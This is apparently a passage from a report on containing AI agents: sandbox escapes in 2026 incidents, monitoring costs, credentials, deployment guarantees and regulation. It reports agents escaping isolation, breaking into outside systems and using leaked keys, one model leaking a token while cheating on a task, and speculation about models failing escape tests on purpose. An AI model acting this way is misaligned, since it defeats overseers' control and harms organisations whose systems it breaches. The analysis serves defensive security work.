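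The reporting tool's effect fits what happened at OpenAI, since a model that can report that a task is impossible has less reason to look for a way out. In May, agents began probing the package service after OpenAI unintentionally gave them tasks that they could not complete because the files they needed were out of reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident. In one of Anthropic's cases, too, a model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

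For the coding agent, Siren's results bear more on the conduct guarantee than on the boundary guarantee. Siren reports no misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the rate in similar scenarios is below about 1 in 570. The evidence is weaker because the scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes, and even 1 in 570 is too high a bound to show that the agent meets the company's target of 1 harmful change in 1,000 tasks. However, Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

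Faisal concludes that clear rules are more effective than any form of isolation. Siren cannot support this conclusion, because it used deliberately weak isolation and did not compare it with sound isolation. According to 杨, Anthropic says that such measures do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. Rules in a prompt also work only if the model follows them, which puts the model back into the trusted computing base. An attacker who plants text in a package could try to persuade the model to ignore the rules.

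### Misconfiguration or a limit of sandboxing

The year's failures have two possible explanations. The companies may have built or run their sandboxes badly, in which case competent engineering would have contained the models. Or capable models may be able to escape any practical sandbox, so better engineering would only delay them.

| Incident | Boundary that failed | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
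| OpenAI, July | Virtual machine, network isolation and isolation between tests | Previously unknown flaws, a shared login and poor handling of warnings |
| OpenAI, September | Network isolation and automatic shutdown | A gap in filtering and a shutdown that did not work |
| Anthropic, four cases | Network isolation | A connection left open |

Most of these incidents support the first reading. An engineer could have closed Anthropic's open connections without knowing anything about AI. The same is probably true of the September filtering gap, although OpenAI missed it despite two months of work on its defences.

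Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's security team in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, an essay he describes as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. He says that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left unrepaired a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

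But Green's account also contains evidence for the second reading. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, which no one could have patched in advance. OpenAI reported one such flaw to the service's developer on 6 July, and two days later agents were exploiting another. Green also notes that agents were still getting out in September and outside investigators keep finding more traces of their activity on public websites.

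Some isolation specialists have reached a similar conclusion about common sandboxes. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that containers don't securely isolate the software inside them, because the kernel they share has flaws, and calls agents already surprisingly good at combining several flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a model with strong hacking skills.

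Even a perfectly built sandbox would not control what passes through the connections it allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an agent in a sandbox with access to certain outside services. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that an agent could include sensitive information in its requests to such services, either because of planted instructions or through its own reasoning. The sandbox would be working as designed, with no misconfiguration or escape.

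The second reading therefore seems right about the sandboxes most companies use, which depend on large kernels, hypervisors and shared services, but it goes too far as a claim about isolation in general. None of these incidents tested an air gap or a formally verified boundary, and removing a service also removes any flaws in it that a model could exploit. The first reading is correct about the causes of most of the incidents, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because mistakes are predictable if a boundary is safe only when thousands of settings are right and no component has an undiscovered flaw.

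### A test to separate the readings

Siren cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic added the weaknesses on purpose. A better test would be whether capable models can escape a sandbox that experts have made as secure as they can.

An independent team could build two boundaries for the same work. The first would be an ordinary virtual machine with a package service, fully updated and checked line by line against its written configuration. The second would be offline, with every package loaded in advance and as little software as possible between the agent and the outside. The team would leave no deliberate weakness in either. It would tell the strongest available models to escape, give them plenty of time and computing power, and record the cause of every escape.

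- If the models escaped only where somebody had departed from the configuration or missed a published repair, the failures of 2026 were mainly misconfiguration.
- If they kept escaping from the first boundary through unknown flaws, even after each round of repairs, ordinary sandboxes have reached their limit.
- If they also kept escaping from the second, the problem would extend to isolation on current hardware, and the case for boxing a more capable system would be much weaker.

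If 300 independent escape attempts all failed, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the chance of escape per attempt is below about 1% for the models tested. That result would not apply to the next generation of models, so the team would have to repeat the test for each new generation.

A model might also fail an escape test deliberately to hide its abilities. In AISI's experiment, the agent worked out from how it was deployed and what it knew about AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Telling the models to escape removes the need to disguise the test, but they could still fail on purpose, so a failed escape is weaker evidence about the isolation than a successful one.

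OpenAI's attacks on its own environments are the closest public example of such a test. Its models escaped from virtual machines that engineers had already hardened, which suggests that careful configuration is not enough for that layer. But OpenAI built the boundary, supplied the attacking models and reported the results itself. An outside team could repeat the attacks after each round of repairs to establish whether escapes were becoming rarer or the models were finding new flaws.

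## What the achievable guarantees mean for deployment

A boundary that withstands every attack by an outside team is useful only if its owner can still work practically behind it. Checks use computing power, and rebuilding a system to contain a model delays the model's work. A check that blocks every harmful case also blocks some harmless ones. People who agree about the theorems and about the failures of 2026 can still disagree about whether the added security justifies these drawbacks.

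### What monitoring and delay have cost

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) it monitored. At that rate, a task using 100 chips would need about 20 more for monitoring, though OpenAI said the overhead varied substantially between tasks.

If OpenAI monitors a share s of its inference, monitoring adds 0.2 × s to the total computing for inference, so monitoring half would add 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this share and would not pass the cost on to customers. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most uses inside and outside the company. The August estimate of 20% came from research work, so it may not hold for customers' short questions. Monitoring improves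 the chance of noticing a problem in time but doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

Delay is harder to measure in money. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some training for two weeks and kept a significant number of jobs for its Astra models on hold until engineers could move them to stronger isolation. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company's policy required a pause once a model's hacking ability reached the level it calls "Critical".

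The pause after the September escape lasted until 1 October. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Much of the rebuilding should be a one-off cost, since later training runs can use the same environments, but monitoring is an expense on every run. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on also bears the cost alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier, so outsiders have reason to want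 more evidence than the company's word.

### The cost of refusing

OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cybersecurity misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. A defender who wants to repair a program and an attacker who wants to break into it may both ask a model to find the program's flaws. When their requests are identical, a filter that reads only the request cannot tell the defender from the attacker.

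A filter that also considers the customer's history can do better, but because attackers are rare, most of the requests it refuses may still come from defenders. Suppose attackers send 1,000 of every million such requests. A filter that catches 99% of them and refuses 1% of the others would stop 990 harmful requests and 9,990 requests from defenders, or about ten from defenders for each harmful one. Ten harmful requests would still get through. The company could stop those too by refusing all million requests, but then no defender could use the model for this work.

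The boundary guarantee blocks much less useful work because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If the company's coding agent has no reason to contact other addresses, blocking them doesn't interfere with its work. The amount of useful work a guarantee blocks therefore depends largely on how closely the forbidden event resembles that work.

### Five deployments

The available guarantees also depend on who controls the machine and what the model can reach from it.

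| Deployment | Guarantees available | Main assumptions | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly released weights | Users can confirm that they have the file the developer tested; a user's data can stay on the user's machine | The published fingerprint is genuine; the user's own isolation works | Secrecy of the weights; any filter, monitor, limit or recall that the developer controls |
| Model served from the developer's cloud | A minimum time for stealing the weights over the network; access only for accounts the developer allows | Every way out passes through the cap; nobody has stolen an account | Complete prevention of misuse |
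| Model on a customer's own machines | The customer's data stays inside; the customer's software cannot read the weights | The customer's isolation works; the processor keeps its secrets and nobody attacks it physically | Secrecy of the weights from a determined customer; monitoring that the customer cannot disconnect |
| Agent with tools and credentials | The agent contacts only listed services; losses stay within what its credentials allow | Each service enforces its limits; the agent cannot obtain other usable credentials | Assurance that a permitted action is the one the user wanted |
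| Frontier training | The model has no route to the internet; its output stops within a fixed time of an order | The isolation has no unknown flaw; the halt mechanism works | Assurance about how the model will behave after further training |

**Openly released weights.** A developer's filters, monitors and off switch are programs that run alongside the model on the developer's machines. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those programs. Even a well-built reference monitor can't prevent this, because the owner of the computer can remove it.

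A copy of the model file keeps the behaviour that the developer trained into the model. But anyone who has the file can remove that behaviour by training the model further, so any claim about how the model behaves applies only to the unaltered version. If someone discovers a dangerous fault after release, the developer can publish a corrected model but cannot recall the copies people already have.

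When a developer releases a model's weights, users can enforce some guarantees themselves. A hospital could keep its patients' records from the developer by running the model on a machine with no network connection. A company could switch its coding agent to released weights without weakening the guarantee on the boundary around the agent, because that guarantee doesn't depend on the model or its developer.

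When a model runs in the developer's cloud, the developer can change a filter, limit outgoing data or close an account without asking anybody. Customers have to trust the developer with their prompts, unless it runs the model on protected hardware and lets them check the attestation.

OpenAI vets customers to try to refuse fewer defenders. 日本時事新聞 describes two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that give stronger abilities only to customers who pass a review. Software can check whether an account has passed the review much more easily than it can judge whether a request is harmful. But the check doesn't show who is using the account today or whether an approved customer has been honest. OpenAI also searches for patterns of misuse across several accounts, which can reveal an attack that no single request would, but perhaps only after the damage is done.

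A bank that cannot send its records outside may want the developer to install a model in the bank's own building. The developer can use attestation to release the weights only to approved software, which may include the developer's filter and monitor. But the bank owns the processor and can tamper with it unobserved. The 2025 attacks, which used cheap equipment, are therefore a greater concern here than in a guarded data centre, and the developer depends heavily on its contract and on the bank's honesty.

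The customer also decides when to install updates. If the bank keeps the machine offline, the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw access, and an outdated filter may stay in place for months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. That division makes sense, but a contract still has to specify who is responsible when a customer misconfigures the developer's filter.

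### Valid credentials inside a sound sandbox

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do something. A sandbox limits where an agent can send requests, and the service that receives a request decides whether to carry it out. If the address is on the sandbox's approved list and the credential is valid, the sandbox and the service both let the request through.

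Suppose the company gives its coding agent a key for publishing new versions of its software. The agent could then deliver a planted security hole to every customer by sending one permitted request to one permitted address, without escaping its confinement. A virtual machine or a formally verified kernel would not prevent this, because the damage happens on other people's computers, where the service and its users act on the request.

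Agents can also obtain credentials they weren't meant to have. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's agents used developer keys found online to access data from the US Census Bureau. A company therefore can't limit what its agent can do just by restricting the keys it issues. The sandbox still helps, because a key for a government database is useless to an agent that can contact only a package service. But if programmers also publish through that service, and one of them has left a publishing key in the repository, the agent can use the key without breaking any network rule.

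Credentials can also leak out. An internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. A 40-character token is 40 bytes, so a cap of 10 megabytes a day on outgoing data would still let 250,000 of them through. Anyone who finds a token can use it from outside the agent's sandbox, where the sandbox has no effect.

The best available guarantee is a limit on the total damage. If a service lets a credential perform at most n actions before it expires, and each action can cost at most L, then

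total loss ≤ n × L

For example, a key that expires after a day and allows ten payments of up to $200 cannot cost the company more than $2,000. This holds whatever the model does, as long as the service enforces both limits and the agent cannot obtain another key. L is much harder to estimate when the action is publishing software, because one bad release can affect every customer.

The company can also keep the key out of the sandbox. The agent would send its request without the key, and the proxy would add the key if the request met the rules. A hijacked agent could then misuse the key through the proxy but could not copy it. CaMeL's labels would help block actions that depend on untrusted text, but they would not show whether a permitted software release was harmful.

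OpenAI accepts some of this risk when its own staff start to use a new model. According to 日本時事新聞, the model is then no longer isolated and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all such use but relies more on the model's training than it does during research. It generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on a feature that lets them decide whether risky operations go ahead. Staff can then stop a harmful action before it takes effect, but only if the feature flags it as risky.

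### Frontier training

In frontier training, the training of a developer's most advanced models, a guarantee about a model's conduct expires quickly because every round of training changes the weights. Tests of an earlier version are weak evidence about the next one, and even tests of a finished model can miss what happens in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI's existing tests had not detected these failures, and the company suspended access.

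OpenAI therefore relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. One reason, according to 日本時事新聞, is the scale of the work. Training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, and a single research project may use far more agents than an ordinary customer would. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

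The 35-second limit on stopping a model is a narrower but more useful promise. OpenAI's central control system stops the model at the servers that generate its output, so the limit does not depend on each researcher's program containing a stop command. The delay arises because those servers check whether a job may continue, then briefly store the answer and reuse it until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, which is sensible for safety but means that a fault in that system can interrupt legitimate research.

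### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", the danger of very large-scale harm. A code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. CSET describes the code as voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement measures include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls.

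Under the code, a provider sets a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says providers must protect models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. The measures include keeping a register of where the weights are stored and preventing copies on devices the provider does not manage.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks the provider to explain to the Commission's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, and mentions RAND's report as relevant guidance. A provider may replace a listed measure if it justifies the alternative. It must also update its report if a serious incident or near miss undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

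California's SB 53 directly imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations.

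| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do about security? | Set a goal, take measures to meet it and justify them to the AI Office | Publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights |
| When must it report stolen weights? | Within five days of learning that its model was involved | Within 15 days of discovery, if the theft causes death or injury |
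| What must it disclose about outside checks? | Any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality | How far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments |

The difference over stolen weights matters because a spy who copied a model and used it quietly might never cause an incident that California's SB 53 requires the developer to report. The law also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

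Both texts require a process, but neither sets a maximum chance of theft or requires proof that a model cannot leave its sandbox. A California Assembly committee described an earlier version of SB 53 as taking a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable and forbids materially false statements about how well the company keeps them. This gives outsiders something definite to check, but it may also encourage companies to promise little, since vague commitments are harder to break.

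Legislators could require narrow guarantees that engineers know how to test, such as a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the model's weights. They have good reason not to demand proof that a model is harmless, because nobody could supply it for a system that writes arbitrary code.

Most of these duties fall on the developer of a very large model, not on a company that rents a server for its coding agent. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it lists indirect prompt injection, a threat to that server, among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software.

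### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both sets of rules. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) said its existing Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

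Under its framework, OpenAI sorts a model's dangerous abilities into tiers and makes a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous tier because it could not rule this out. This approach accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, as a sound security check does.

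Among its security measures, OpenAI lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people, limits on how fast staff can query a model, and employee screening. It runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", which normally limit the models' outgoing connections. It also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits. These are established checks on how a company manages security, but they don't show that it could stop a capable thief.

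The public document doesn't specify which class of attacker these measures should stop, and it gives no figure for outgoing data or an acceptable failure rate. The version for regulators may be more specific. The framework covers models used only inside OpenAI in some cases, mainly where a model might get around oversight. In July, less than two months after OpenAI published the framework, the company's models got past their isolation during a hacking test and reached the internet. The phrase "restricted egress by default" described OpenAI's normal practice accurately enough, but it did not guarantee that no agent could get out.

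### Who checks

Outside testers sometimes see too little to confirm a company's account of its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past OpenAI's safeguards, in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

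OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims or add evidence for them. But the Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice when it assesses risks and safeguards.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigated the July intrusion with the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, while Redwood Research and the research organisation METR published their own reports. OpenAI also wrote in its November account of its safeguards that third parties test its most capable models before release.

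Checks made just before a release or after an accident can miss what happens during training. An assessor working inside OpenAI might have learned that staff had dismissed the June alert, or that agents were leaving each other messages.

Such an assessor would still need the company's agreement, and a narrow scope could exclude the system that fails. A company that chooses its own assessors can also avoid those most likely to criticise it.

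An assessor with deep access is an insider whom a thief could bribe or deceive. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes how attackers might exploit different kinds of access and compares the risks. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model needs far less protection than one who can read internal code, but also learns much less about the company's security.

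Secrecy can protect the tests as well as the model, because a developer that cannot see the test prompts cannot train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a privately run assessment in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. It also reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026, has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. Such levels could help readers distinguish a quick test from a thorough inspection.

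None of these arrangements covers the company's own server. An assessor who tests a developer's models will not find a forgotten publishing key in the repository or a faulty rule in the proxy. The company has to check for such problems itself or hire someone to do it, and check again whenever it gives the agent a new tool or credential.
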